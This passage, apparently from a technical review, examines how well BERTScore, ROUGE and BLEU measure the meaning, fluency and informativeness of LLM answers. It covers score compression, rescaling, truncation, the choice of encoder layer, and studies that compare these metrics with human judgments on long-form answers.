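Suppose "is" appears in 90% of the references in a test set, "dose" in 10% and "safe" in 5%. Using natural logarithms, their idf weights are 0.11, 2.30 and 3.00. Recall for the dangerous answer falls from 0.933 to 0.908, because the mismatched word now has more than half of the total weight. But idf would give little weight to "not", a common word that can reverse an answer's meaning.

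In the first tests, idf weighting clearly helped with image captions but only sometimes with translations, so it is optional. According to the documentation for the developers' *bert-score* package on PyPI, the weights become inaccurate when there are few references. With a single reference, every word in it has an idf of −log 1 = 0, so the weighted average is undefined.

### Why opposites can have similar vectors

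"Safe" and "dangerous" can have a similarity of 0.85 because BERT learned from the contexts in which words occur, and opposites often occur in the same ones. Either word could fill the gap in "the dose is ___", and both appear near words such as "patients", "drug" and "risk". BERT therefore doesn't represent opposite meanings with vectors that point in opposite directions, which would have a cosine of −1.

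The comparison also depends on which layer of the model the word embeddings come from. *LMMS Reloaded* (2021) cites research in which BERT's top layers reflected how related two words are more than how similar their meanings are. For example, "safe" and "dangerous" are closely related because they answer the same question, even though they have opposite meanings.

Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, list other known weaknesses of BERT that could affect BERTScore, including that it handles negation poorly and represents numbers imprecisely. In their own tests on translations and corrected essays, BERTScore was less sensitive to small errors when the candidate's wording was close to the reference.

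### Why scores bunch near the top

Even unrelated texts get high scores. Hugging Face's *Metric Card for BERT Score*, the documentation for another widely used version, reports 0.74 for "hello world" against "goodnight moon" and 0.57 for "general kenobi" against "the sun is shining". These scores come from DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. With the large version of RoBERTa, a retrained BERT that is the usual choice for English, scores often lie between 0.85 and 0.95. According to release notes for the developers' package, on PyUp, "the numerical scores of good and bad examples are very similar".

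Unrelated texts probably score high because the encoder's vectors all point in broadly similar directions. If the directions were spread evenly, the cosine between two random words would average 0. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found an average of about 0.6 in most of the lower layers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and almost 1 in the last layer. It found a similar pattern in BERT and concluded that the vectors occupy a "narrow cone". *IsoScore* (2021) disputes this. It sampled 250,000 pairs of words, found the directions more evenly spread than earlier studies had, and argued that even very uneven vectors need not form a cone. How the vectors are arranged is unsettled, but the high scores for unrelated texts are easy to reproduce.

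#### Rescaling

Zhang and colleagues offer a correction. They pair up random sentences from the web, calculate BERTScore for each pair, and use the average as a baseline b. The rescaled score is:

(score − b) / (1 − b)

After rescaling, an average pair of unrelated sentences scores about 0, and a perfect match still scores 1. In PyPI's example for English, rescaling turns an F1 of 0.959 into 0.759, which implies that the baseline b is about 0.83. With that baseline, the dangerous answer's 0.933 becomes 0.103/0.17 = 0.61, and the harmless answer's 0.960 becomes 0.76. The gap looks larger, but the dangerous answer's score still looks respectable.

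Rescaling can't change a ranking, because it subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same positive number. *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines* points out that correlations with human ratings also stay the same, for the same reason.

Rescaling changes what a cutoff means. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) used BERTScore to judge answers to short factual questions, marking those that scored at least 0.5 as correct. They considered 0.5 the most natural threshold. Unrelated sentences easily pass 0.5 on the raw RoBERTa scale, but a rescaled score of 0.5 corresponds to a raw score of about 0.915.

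They also put the question in front of both the reference and the candidate, which gave every pair some identical words. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset, BERTScore agreed with human verdicts on 67.5% to 76.0% of answers, depending on the system that wrote them. Checking for the reference answer's exact words agreed with people more often, on 80.3% to 89.7% of answers. For three of the five systems, even marking every answer correct would have agreed with people more often than BERTScore did. For Bing Chat, one of the three, people accepted 79.9% of the answers, while BERTScore's verdicts matched theirs on 67.5%.

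### The first tests

#### Translations

Zhang and colleagues compared BERTScore with human ratings from the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation. For single sentences translated into English, Kendall's τ was:

| Translated from | BLEU | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0.233 | 0.404 |
| German | 0.415 | 0.550 |
| Estonian | 0.285 | 0.397 |
| Finnish | 0.154 | 0.296 |
| Russian | 0.228 | 0.353 |
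| Turkish | 0.145 | 0.292 |
| Chinese | 0.178 | 0.264 |

BERTScore also did better in all seven translation directions out of English. For German, it ordered about 78% of pairs of translations as people did, against 71% for BLEU. For Chinese, the figures were about 63% and 59%.

BERTScore had less room to improve on BLEU in scoring whole systems. For German-to-English systems, BLEU's Pearson correlation with human ratings was already 0.971, and BERTScore's was 0.999. For the five Turkish-to-English systems, however, BERTScore's F1 had a lower correlation than BLEU (0.499 against 0.657), and its recall had almost none (0.054).

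The paper also lists sentences on which BERTScore and people disagreed most. It ranks 560 German-to-English translations by their similarity to the reference, with 1 as the most similar. These four cases show both the benefit of comparing vectors and its cost:

| Reference | Candidate | People | BERTScore | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to cut up to 30,000 jobs" | "will reduce jobs up to 30.000" | 119 | 39 | 441 |
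| "knowledge of the German language" | "knowledge of English" | 558 | 131 | 313 |
| "still running in the driveway" | "still in the driveway" | 299 | 49 | 71 |
| "about 5ft 11in tall" | "about 1,80 metres in size" | 124 | 551 | 528 |

BERTScore ranked a paraphrase about job cuts high, while BLEU ranked it low. But BERTScore also ranked a translation with the wrong language in the top quarter, although people ranked it almost last. In another example, BERTScore failed to match two heights that were the same.

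#### Image captions

The second test used 12 systems from a 2015 captioning contest, with about five reference captions per image. The human measure was the share of a system's captions that people judged at least as good as a human caption. The Pearson correlations were:

| Metric | Correlation |
|---|---|
| BERTScore recall, with idf | 0.917 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.888 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.322 |
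| ROUGE-L | 0.090 |
| BLEU | −0.019 |
| BERTScore precision | −0.105 |

Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 in general because it was the most reliable version for translation. On captions, it did far worse than recall because it also includes precision, which had no useful relation to people's judgments there. Someone applying BERTScore to a new kind of text, such as open-ended answers, can't tell in advance whether to trust precision, recall or F1.

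#### Swapped words

The third test used PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs made by swapping words. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" have the same words but different meanings. The false medicine answer, which swaps adults and infants, contains the same kind of error. A good metric should give real paraphrases higher scores than such pairs.

Zhang and colleagues used AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well each metric separates real paraphrases from false ones. The curve plots the share of real paraphrases that score above a cutoff against the share of false ones that do, as the cutoff is lowered. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen real paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect metric gives 1.

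| Metric | Ordinary question pairs | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.707 | 0.527 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.740 | 0.536 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.761 | 0.685 |

The ordinary pairs are questions from the website Quora, some duplicates and others only related. On PAWS, BLEU and ROUGE-L were barely better than guessing. BERTScore did better because a word's vector partly reflects its role in the sentence, but it would still score a false paraphrase above a real one almost a third of the time. Its drop from 0.761 on the Quora pairs removes more than a quarter of its advantage over guessing, though Zhang and colleagues describe the drop as slight. A BERT model trained specifically to recognize word swaps reached 0.831 on PAWS.

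The translation, caption and PAWS tests all used single sentences. Another test, in an appendix, used shortened versions of sentences and short paragraphs. Of precision, recall and F1, recall correlated best with ratings of meaning (0.64), and precision correlated best with ratings of grammar (0.47).

### What changes with paragraphs

BERTScore rates each token by its best match anywhere in the other text. A longer text offers more candidates, hundreds in a 300-word answer, so the best match may be close even if it comes from a passage about something else. The vectors carry some information about context, but BERTScore does not check whether the matched words belong to the same statement.

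BERTScore can overrate vague sentences. *Computational Analysis of Semantic Connections Between Herman Melville Reading and Writing* (2026) used it to look for links between Melville's own texts and the books he read. Very short, generic sentences got high precision because they matched many places in the reference text, even where there was no meaningful similarity. A stock sentence in an LLM's answer could get high precision for the same reason.

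Averaging over a long text also reduces the effect of each error. Suppose a candidate has 100 tokens, 99 of which have a best-match similarity of 0.97. If the last token is "harmless", with a similarity of 0.93 to "safe", precision is 0.9696. If it is "dangerous", with a similarity of 0.85, precision is 0.9688. The difference is 0.0008, or about 0.005 after rescaling, although the two answers give opposite advice. In the three-word version, the same substitution lowered the score by 0.027.

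The baseline b is also less reliable for paragraphs, because it comes from pairs of single sentences. Each token has more chances of a good match in two unrelated paragraphs, so they probably score above b. An answer unrelated to the reference may therefore get a rescaled score somewhat above 0.

#### Text beyond the encoder's limit

BERT and RoBERTa accept at most 512 tokens, two of which are special markers. That leaves 510 for the text, or roughly 400 English words. According to the package's PyPI page, BERTScore is "undefined" for longer texts, which the package cuts off at the limit.

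The 327-word jellyfish answer would probably fit within the model's input limit, but many LLM answers would not. If a candidate begins with 500 words of correct background and ends with a dangerous recommendation, the recommendation doesn't affect its score. A correct conclusion in the same place doesn't raise the score either, and recall falls if the reference makes that point early enough to be scored.

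Other packages handle long texts differently. Lightning AI's *BERT Score*, the documentation for the TorchMetrics version, gives a maximum of 512 tokens, with longer texts "to be trimmed". But it also lists a truncation setting that is off by default, so it is safer to set it explicitly for long answers. Hugging Face's version can stop with an error for some encoders because their files don't include a maximum length. A proposed fix on GitHub would limit those encoders to 512 tokens.

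Some researchers have switched to encoders with higher limits:

- *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (2024) used one encoder for short explanations and another, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, for full peer reviews.
- *Granularity is crucial when applying differential privacy to text* (2024) scored translated documents with Longformer, which accepts 4,096 tokens. No baseline existed for it, so the researchers had to calculate their own.
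- *HOLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark of logical reasoning, uses ModernBERT, an encoder that Warner and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, designed for up to 8,192 tokens. It splits even longer texts into overlapping windows, then matches tokens across the full texts.

These methods prevent the loss of text, but they also let each token search a longer text for its one good match.

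### How the model, layer and language change the score

BERTScore's PyPI page lists about 130 supported encoders. The default for English is RoBERTa-large, with separate defaults for English scientific text, Chinese and Turkish. All other languages default to a multilingual BERT, which Zhang and colleagues caution is less stable for languages with little training data.

The same raw score can mean very different things under different encoders. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, an English-to-German translation system averaged 0.867 with multilingual BERT, which became 0.66 after rescaling. With RoBERTa-large and English text, 0.867 would become about 0.21. Hugging Face and TorchMetrics both leave rescaling off by default, so a reported "BERTScore of 0.87" is almost impossible to interpret without further details.

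Zhang and colleagues chose a layer for each encoder separately, picking the one whose scores correlated best with human ratings of translated sentences from 2016. They chose layer 17 of 24 for RoBERTa-large, 9 of 12 for the base version of BERT, and 7 of 24 for the large version of XLNet, another encoder. The correlation fell sharply in the final layers. These choices are still the package's defaults, so LLM answers are usually scored with settings chosen using translations made a decade ago.

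Among newer encoders, the best layer varies from model to model. Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation*, used BERTScore to choose the better of two automatic transcripts of French speech, and compared its choices with people's. They tested every layer of each model. The middle layers were often best, but for several models the last layer was, and they could not predict which it would be. The two best models were Sentence-CamemBERT-large, a French encoder with further training on whole sentences, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a much larger model based on an LLM. The same kind of sentence training made the smaller CamemBERT worse.

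*A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes BERTScore as the most widely used embedding metric, although many researchers report better results with alternatives. The package's PyPI page now recommends DeBERTa-xlarge-MNLI over the default encoder because it agrees better with human ratings. This encoder had extra training on whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. The same kind of training improved BERT's correlation with human ratings by 0.003 to 0.028 in all seven language pairs that Zhang and colleagues tried. *Controlling Summarization Length Through EOS Token Weighting* (2025) uses layer 40 of DeBERTa-xlarge-MNLI for summaries, while *Cross-Examination Framework* (2026) uses the older multilingual BERT so that one encoder covers all its languages.

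BERTScore can differ even with the same encoder, depending on which layer the vectors come from. *HOLogicBench* takes ModernBERT-base's vectors from layer 22. A recent package, documented in *Source code for modern_bert_score.bert_score*, includes a ready-made version of the same model whose name indicates layer 12.

The developers' package prints a code like sacreBLEU's signature with each result. The code records the encoder, the layer, the idf setting, the software versions and whether the score is rescaled. On PyPI, the developers ask researchers to publish it, because a new version of the underlying software can change the score. The example on PyPI doesn't show whether the package cut off any text, so researchers scoring long answers need to report that separately.

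## Do the scores measure informativeness, fluency and meaning?

Papers often report ROUGE-1 as a measure of informativeness, ROUGE-L as a measure of fluency and BERTScore as a measure of meaning. All three scores measure how similar an answer is to the same reference, but these labels make them look like separate findings about the answer. Most of the labels come from brief remarks in early papers that did not test them, and later tests support them only weakly.

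### Where the labels come from

Papineni and colleagues wrote that a translation that uses the same single words as the references "tends to satisfy adequacy", meaning it conveys the content of the source, and that longer matches "account for fluency". They scored their five systems on matching runs of one, two, three and four words, and every length gave the same ranking. Judges who read only English, and who rated readability and fluency, gave that ranking too, so the experiment could not show which lengths measure adequacy and which measure fluency.

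Lin made a similar remark in the slides he used to present ROUGE in 2004, where he wrote that counting runs of two or more words "estimates the fluency of summaries". But the human scores on those slides measure content coverage, not fluency. His gunman example also counts against calling ROUGE-2 a measure of fluency, because ROUGE-2 ranks "the gunman police killed", which is not a complete sentence, above "police kill the gunman".

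Researchers on summarization then settled on different labels. *Neural Summarization by Extracting Sentences and Words* (2016) reports ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 "as a means of assessing informativeness" and ROUGE-L as a means of assessing fluency, and Liu and Lapata (2019), in *Text Summarization with Pretrained Encoders*, use nearly the same sentence. ROUGE-2 had thus moved from fluency to informativeness, apparently without any new evidence. Usage is still inconsistent:

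- *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) repeats the labels, but soon afterwards calls ROUGE as a whole, along with BERTScore, an indicator of informativeness that is not sufficient for judging overall quality.
- *A Data-driven Latent Semantic Analysis for Automatic Text Summarization* (2022) prefers ROUGE-1 because it supposedly reveals fluency.
- Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025), in *JUDGEBERT*, describe BLEU as a common measure of fluency for simplified texts.

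The 2016 paper also asked people to rank summaries, and it defined informativeness for them as capturing the important information in the article and fluency as well-formed English. Neither definition involves a reference summary.

BERTScore is said to measure meaning, which is a more ambitious claim. Zhang and colleagues state that the goal of comparing a text with a reference is "to evaluate semantic equivalence", or sameness of meaning. *COMPASS* (2026), which describes a framework for AI agents, says that BERTScore captures "fine-grained semantic similarity". Similarity is a weaker claim than equivalence, because two sentences can be similar in most respects and still contradict each other.

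### What shared words can show

Shared words are evidence of informativeness only if the reference contains the facts a reader needs, and often it doesn't. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, had experts rate news summaries from 1 to 5, including the reference summaries that came with the dataset. The references averaged 3.77 for relevance, and 10 of the 17 sets of machine summaries scored higher. Many references contained links or teasers for other articles, so a summary could raise its ROUGE-1 by including the teasers too. Oliva and colleagues cite research on GPT-3's summaries in which new references by freelance writers improved ROUGE-L's correlation with ratings of faithfulness.

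The shared words must also play the same roles in both texts. In the false medicine answer they don't, yet its ROUGE-1 is perfect.

The fluency label can fail in both directions. Suppose the reference is "plants need light because they use it to make sugar":

| Candidate | Fluent? | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| without sunshine a leaf cannot produce food | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
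| use it to make sugar because they plants need light | no | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| plants need light they use make sugar | no | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0 |

The first candidate is good English but shares no words with the reference. The second is the reference cut into three pieces and rearranged, which breaks only two pairs of neighboring words. The third omits "because", "it" and "to". ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, so it barely penalizes these omissions. In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn argue more generally that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation.

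### Topic, agreement and truth

"Meaning" can refer to at least three properties of an answer: whether it is about the same topic as the reference, whether it agrees with what the reference states, and whether it is true. The first two pairs below come from *Understanding the Extent to which Content Quality Metrics Measure the Information Quality* (Deutsch and Roth, 2021), and the third is invented.

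| What the pair shares | Reference | Candidate | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic only | Federer beat Nadal yesterday | Federer and Nadal's match was close | 0.36 |
| Topic and content | Federer beat Nadal yesterday | Nadal lost to Federer | 0.50 |
| Topic and content, both false | The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | From the Moon you can see the Great Wall of China | 0.76 |

ROUGE-1 happens to rank the first two pairs correctly, but "Nadal beat Federer yesterday" would score 1.00 even though it means the opposite of the reference. In the third case, the true sentence "The Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon" scores 0.95 against the false reference, higher than the sentence that agrees with that reference.

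A better comparison of meanings would fix only part of this problem. It could show that two sentences about the Great Wall disagree, but not which one is wrong. BERTScore and any other metric that uses only the reference and the candidate have this limit.

### Does each score follow its own quality?

If the labels were right, ROUGE-L should agree with people about fluency better than about other qualities, and ROUGE-1 should agree with them best about content. Fabbri and colleagues collected the ratings needed to check this. They took summaries of 100 news articles by 16 models, one of them in two versions, and had three experts and five crowdworkers rate each summary for four qualities:

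- coherence: whether the sentences build on each other to form an organized whole
- consistency: whether the article supports every statement
- fluency: whether the individual sentences are well written
- relevance: whether the summary selects the important content

Relevance is the closest to informativeness. The table gives Kendall's τ between the metrics and the experts' ratings over the 17 sets of summaries, with 11 references per article:

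| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.06 | −0.19 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |

ROUGE-1, which is supposed to measure informativeness, agreed with the experts about fluency better than ROUGE-L did. Ignoring ties, ROUGE-1 ordered about 76% of the pairs of systems as the experts did, against 63% for ROUGE-L, so its margin over the 50% expected by chance was twice as large. It also agreed with the experts more about fluency than about relevance.

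These results are weak evidence that ROUGE-1 measures fluency better than the other scores do. For 13 of the 17 sets, the average fluency rating was between 4.74 and 4.94 out of 5, so much of the fluency ranking depends on differences of a few hundredths of a point. Ratings for the different qualities also tended to rise together, with newer models such as BART, T5 and Pegasus doing best on most of them. A metric that responded only to content would therefore still have correlated somewhat with fluency.

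The high values for consistency have a similar explanation. Most of these models copied heavily from the article, which keeps a summary consistent with it and also produces long matches with the references. A measure of the length of the copied passages, which uses no reference, had a τ of 0.65 with consistency, about as high as that of BERTScore recall. An LLM that answers a question from memory has no article to copy, so this correlation probably doesn't hold for its answers.

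Raters find it hard to judge these qualities separately. One factually correct summary contained the phrase "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, while the crowdworkers gave it 2.8 and 3.2. Across all summaries, the correlation between experts and crowdworkers was close to 0. A study that relies on untrained raters may therefore conclude that a metric measures fluency when the raters were scoring their overall impression.

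#### Fluency without a reference

Kann, Rothe and Filippova (2018), in *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation*, tested ROUGE-L as a measure of the fluency of individual texts. They used 2,955 outputs from four programs that shorten sentences or two-sentence paragraphs, with human ratings of fluency from 1 to 3. ROUGE-L had a Pearson correlation with the ratings of 0.43 with three to five references and 0.41 with one. They dropped BLEU after initial experiments because its correlation was so low.

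ROUGE-L therefore contained some information about fluency, but a score that used no reference did slightly better, at 0.45. It asks how probable a language model finds the sentence S:

SLOR(S) = (ln p_M(S) − ln p_u(S)) / |S|

Here p_M is the model's probability for the whole sentence, p_u is the product of the probabilities of its words taken separately, and |S| is the number of words. Subtracting the second term keeps a word from lowering the score just because it is rare. For example, "He is a citizen of Tuvalu" is as fluent as "He is a citizen of France", although "Tuvalu" is less common.

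ROUGE-L's correlation with fluency also varied widely between the four programs, at 0.47, 0.39, 0.26 and 0.01. One program was much more fluent than the others, averaging 2.22 against 1.30 to 1.51, so part of the overall correlation may reflect the difference between that program and the rest. SLOR's correlations varied less, from 0.26 to 0.36, though ROUGE-L's were higher for two of the four programs.

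### Shared information or shared topic?

Deutsch and Roth traced ROUGE-1 and BERTScore back to the token matches that produce them, to learn why a score is high, which correlations can't show. They used news summaries by 58 systems from the 2008 Text Analysis Conference, each with four human references. Experts had already marked every unit of content in these texts, giving phrases that express the same information the same mark, whatever their wording.

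On average, only 25% of a summary's ROUGE-1 score and 15% of its BERTScore came from matches between phrases with the same mark. The ROUGE figure is an upper limit because, when a word occurred several times, Deutsch and Roth chose the pairing that gave the highest share.

They also sorted the matches by grammar. Matches between nouns, names, verbs and similar keywords counted as topic. Matches counted as information only if a verb matched together with its subject or object, as in "Joey walked". The table shows what percentage of each score came from each kind of match, for the 2008 summaries and for newer summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The kinds overlap, so the columns don't add up to 100.

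| Kind of match | ROUGE-1, 2008 | BERTScore, 2008 | ROUGE-1, CNN/Daily Mail | BERTScore, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 70.6 | 57.9 | 75.0 | 59.2 |
| Stopwords | 54.6 | 32.4 | 48.4 | 28.7 |
| Information | 2.2 | 0.9 | 6.7 | 3.2 |

The grammatical test is strict. As Deutsch and Roth acknowledge, "the Turkish journalist" states a nationality without a verb, so the test doesn't count a match on that phrase as information. The 25% and 15% from the experts' marks are the fairer estimates.

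Even those figures need careful interpretation, because the matches that make up most of a score are not necessarily the ones that make it vary. If every summary gets about the same credit for "the" and "of", that credit doesn't affect the ranking. BERTScore also gives fairly high similarities to unrelated tokens, which lowers the share of every text's score that comes from real agreement. Deutsch and Roth's correlations are more favorable to the metrics. Both ROUGE-1 and BERTScore had a Pearson correlation of 0.59 with the Pyramid Score, which experts calculate from the content units a summary shares with the references. QAEval, which turns the reference into questions and looks for the answers in the candidate, drew 42% of its score from matching information, but its correlation with the Pyramid Score was no better, at 0.57.

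The scores reflect shared information to a moderate degree, but largely because they reflect shared topics. When Deutsch and Roth calculated ROUGE from noun phrases alone, which identify a summary's topic but little of what it claims, the correlation with people's overall ratings fell only from 0.49 to 0.45 for single summaries and from 0.80 to 0.79 for whole systems.

Topic was a useful stand-in there because the systems had to pick a few important points from about ten documents, and picking the wrong ones changed the topic. But most LLM answers to "how do vaccines work?" will mention antibodies and the immune system, so similarity of topic probably separates answers to a single question less well.

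### What an 82% overrating rate means

Beauchemin and colleagues tested the claim about meaning on Quebec insurance forms, where small changes in wording matter. For example, "automobile" and "vehicle" are nearly interchangeable in everyday language, but in Quebec law a bicycle is a vehicle and not an automobile. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write simplified French versions of 297 passages from the forms. Five law students then rated from 1 to 10 how well each simplification preserved the legal meaning.

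BERTScore F1, multiplied by ten to fit the students' scale, was higher than the students' average rating for 74 of the 90 test pairs (82.22%). Much of this overrating probably comes from raw scores bunching near the top of the scale rather than from a failure to measure meaning. Suppose a simplification has a raw BERTScore of 0.92 and the students give it 6. Multiplying by ten gives 9.2, which is too high. Rescaling first, with the baseline of 0.83 from the English example, gives 5.3, which is too low. Rescaling could therefore turn many overratings into underratings without changing the ranking.

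Other results from the study confirm that the overrating rate is a poor guide to accuracy:

| Metric | Rated higher than people did | Pearson's r with people |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 82% | 0.46 |
| MeaningBERT | 82% | 0.17 |
| Coverage | 28% | 0.19 |
| QuestEval | 28% | −0.05 |
| JUDGEBERT | 0% | 0.74 |

Of the seven existing metrics in the study, BERTScore correlated best with the human ratings. Only JUDGEBERT, which Beauchemin and colleagues trained on the students' ratings of other passages, did better. QuestEval rarely exceeded the human ratings, but its scores had almost no relation to them. JUDGEBERT never exceeded them, which is odd because a well-calibrated metric should err in both directions.

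But the compressed scale can't be the whole explanation, because MeaningBERT, a model trained to rate whether two sentences mean the same, doesn't use BERTScore's cosine scale and still overrated just as many pairs. Both metrics may have given high scores to simplifications that kept the everyday meaning but lost a legal detail. Both also rely on English models, which Beauchemin and colleagues applied to French text. The students disagreed a great deal as well. Their Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.10. Two of the five were much stricter than the others and pulled the averages down. The published figures don't show how much each cause contributed to the 82%.

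The correlation of 0.46 is the more informative result, and it means that BERTScore ranks simplifications better than chance but makes many mistakes. When Beauchemin and colleagues added pairs of identical sentences and pairs of unrelated ones, the correlation rose to 0.94. BERTScore distinguishes copies from unrelated texts very well, but someone grading answers usually needs to distinguish a good paraphrase from one that has lost something important.

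### Whether fluency still separates answers

Beauchemin and colleagues did not ask the students to rate fluency, because GPT-4's simplifications had averaged 2.98 out of 3 for it in earlier research. If every answer is about equally fluent, even a perfect measure of fluency can't rank them. Kann and colleagues point out that the measure's correlation with human ratings is then 0 or undefined. So if one current LLM scores three points higher than another on ROUGE-L in English, the cause is almost certainly a difference in wording, length or content rather than fluency.

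Fluency may still vary among small models or in languages with little training text. In those cases, a score like SLOR, which is computed from the sentence itself, would measure fluency more directly.

Coherence is more useful to measure than fluency in a long answer, since well-written sentences can still form a disorganized explanation. In the *SummEval* ratings, the systems' average coherence ranged from 2.28 to 4.18, even though most systems were almost perfectly fluent. Most of the metrics also agreed with the experts less on coherence than on any other quality, and ROUGE-L's correlation with the experts' ratings was close to zero (τ = 0.07).

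The last column of this table gives the most that these results support for each metric:

| Metric | What it counts | Quality claimed for it | What the evidence allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Single words shared with the reference, in any order | Informativeness, sometimes fluency | Similar vocabulary and topic; a moderate sign of shared content in summaries |
| ROUGE-2 | Shared two-word runs | Fluency at first, later informativeness | Similar phrasing; no separate support for either label |
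| ROUGE-L | The longest series of shared words in the same order | Fluency | Similar wording and order; a weak to moderate sign of fluency among older systems whose fluency varied |
| BLEU-4 | Shared runs of one to four words, with a penalty for short texts | Adequacy from short runs, fluency from long ones | Similar phrasing; the original test could not separate the two qualities |
| BERTScore | The closest vector match for each token | Semantic equivalence | Related words and topic; a moderate sign of preserved meaning, but not proof that two texts agree |

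## How well do the scores agree with people on long answers?

On open questions, ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore usually agree with people only slightly more often than chance, and sometimes no more often than chance. Agreement is often higher when a good answer must contain particular names, facts or technical phrases.

### Choosing the better of two answers

The first study devoted to evaluating long answers was *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023), published four years after ELI5. The researchers hired 13 experts in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, technology and history. For each Reddit question, an expert read two answers, chose the better one and explained why, which took 15 to 30 minutes. Reddit users had written both answers in some pairs, while other pairs included an answer from a version of GPT-3. The experts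 worked without a reference answer, but the metrics needed one, so the researchers used another Reddit user's answer.

Xu and colleagues added comparisons from an earlier study by Krishna and colleagues and from OpenAI's earlier work on WebGPT, a model that searched the web before answering. The table shows how often each method picked the same answer as people, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

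| Comparisons | Pairs | ROUGE | BERTScore | Always the longer answer | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 129 | 58% | 57% | 68% | 80% |
| WebGPT, human against model | 637 | 53% | 57% | 52% | 73% |
| WebGPT, model against model | 1,923 | 53% | 51% | 57% | 73% |
| Krishna and colleagues, human against model | 419 | 43% | 46% | 61% | not measured |
| Krishna and colleagues, model against model | 370 | 52% | 61% | 48% | not measured |

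Neither metric predicted people's preferences reliably. ROUGE matched the experts' choices 58% of the time, but on only 109 pairs, because the history questions had no spare answer to use as a reference. The margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so the result is compatible with guessing. Always choosing the longer answer matched the experts more often than either metric did. In Krishna and colleagues' comparisons of human and model answers, people preferred the human answer 81% of the time, so a metric that always scored the human answer higher would have agreed with them that often. ROUGE agreed with them 43% of the time.

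Some metrics did better on a single quality. BERTScore agreed with people about which answer was more coherent in 62% of the WebGPT pairs and in 69% of Krishna and colleagues' pairs of model answers. But it agreed in only 39% of the pairs with one human answer and one model answer, so it can't serve as a general measure of coherence. QAFactEval, which checks an answer against source documents instead of a reference answer, had the best result for factual accuracy, at 69%. On the same pairs, ROUGE scored 46% and BERTScore 48%.

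Even the experts disagreed on about a fifth of the pairs of answers, often because they valued different things. One expert preferred an answer about baldness because it covered both hormones and environmental causes, while the other answer gave a single theory. Xu and colleagues concluded that one overall score for a long answer is not meaningful and recommended measuring qualities such as completeness and accuracy separately.

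The metrics could have been at a disadvantage in this study because the experts didn't see the reference and had to choose a winner even when the answers were equally good. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) changed both conditions. It contains 7,323 comparisons on 1,618 questions, with 6,130 of the comparisons in English and the rest in Chinese. The English questions came from the same Reddit forum as ELI5, and the Chinese ones came from practice papers and entrance examinations. Two experts checked that each reference contained everything needed to answer the question. Annotators then listed the key points in the reference, looked for them in both answers, and chose the more complete answer or declared a tie.

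The table shows how often each method gave the same verdict as the annotators. The "people" are three further annotators with doctorates.

| Method | English | English, ties removed | Chinese | Chinese, ties removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.3% | not reported | 76.5% | not reported |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 61.7% | 66.3% | 53.2% | 61.4% |
| ROUGE-1 | 55.5% | 57.5% | 49.7% | 53.8% |
| BERTScore | 54.1% | 56.0% | 52.4% | 56.6% |
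| Always the longer answer | 42.8% | 42.7% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

ROUGE and BERTScore almost never give two long answers the same score, even after rounding to three decimal places, so they miss nearly every tie in the human judgments. But removing those ties raised their accuracy in English by only about two points, so ties explain little of the gap between the metrics and people.

Choosing answers by length alone could agree with people at least as often as ROUGE-1 or BERTScore did. In English, the longer answer won only 42.7% of the pairs without ties, so always choosing the shorter answer would have been right about 57% of the time. That is as good as ROUGE-1 and slightly better than BERTScore. In Chinese, always choosing the longer answer did slightly better than BERTScore and clearly better than ROUGE-1. However, nobody could have known in advance which rule to use for which language.

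These comparisons were deliberately hard. The human answers in a pair had similar votes or exam marks, and the model answers came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, two models of similar strength that are now old. Fan, Ling and colleagues avoided stronger models because annotators would have found their answers harder to tell apart, making annotation more expensive. On the Chinese questions, the methods they compared were less accurate when both answers came from models, as they usually do when someone compares two LLMs.

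### Factual questions and open ones

The clearest evidence that the type of question matters comes from Xian and colleagues, who gave three kinds of question to the same seven LLMs. They collected 5,236 answers, and people rated 2,079 of them for correctness and informativeness, with the reference answer shown beside each one. The questions came from three datasets:

- WikiEval has factual questions based on 50 Wikipedia pages.
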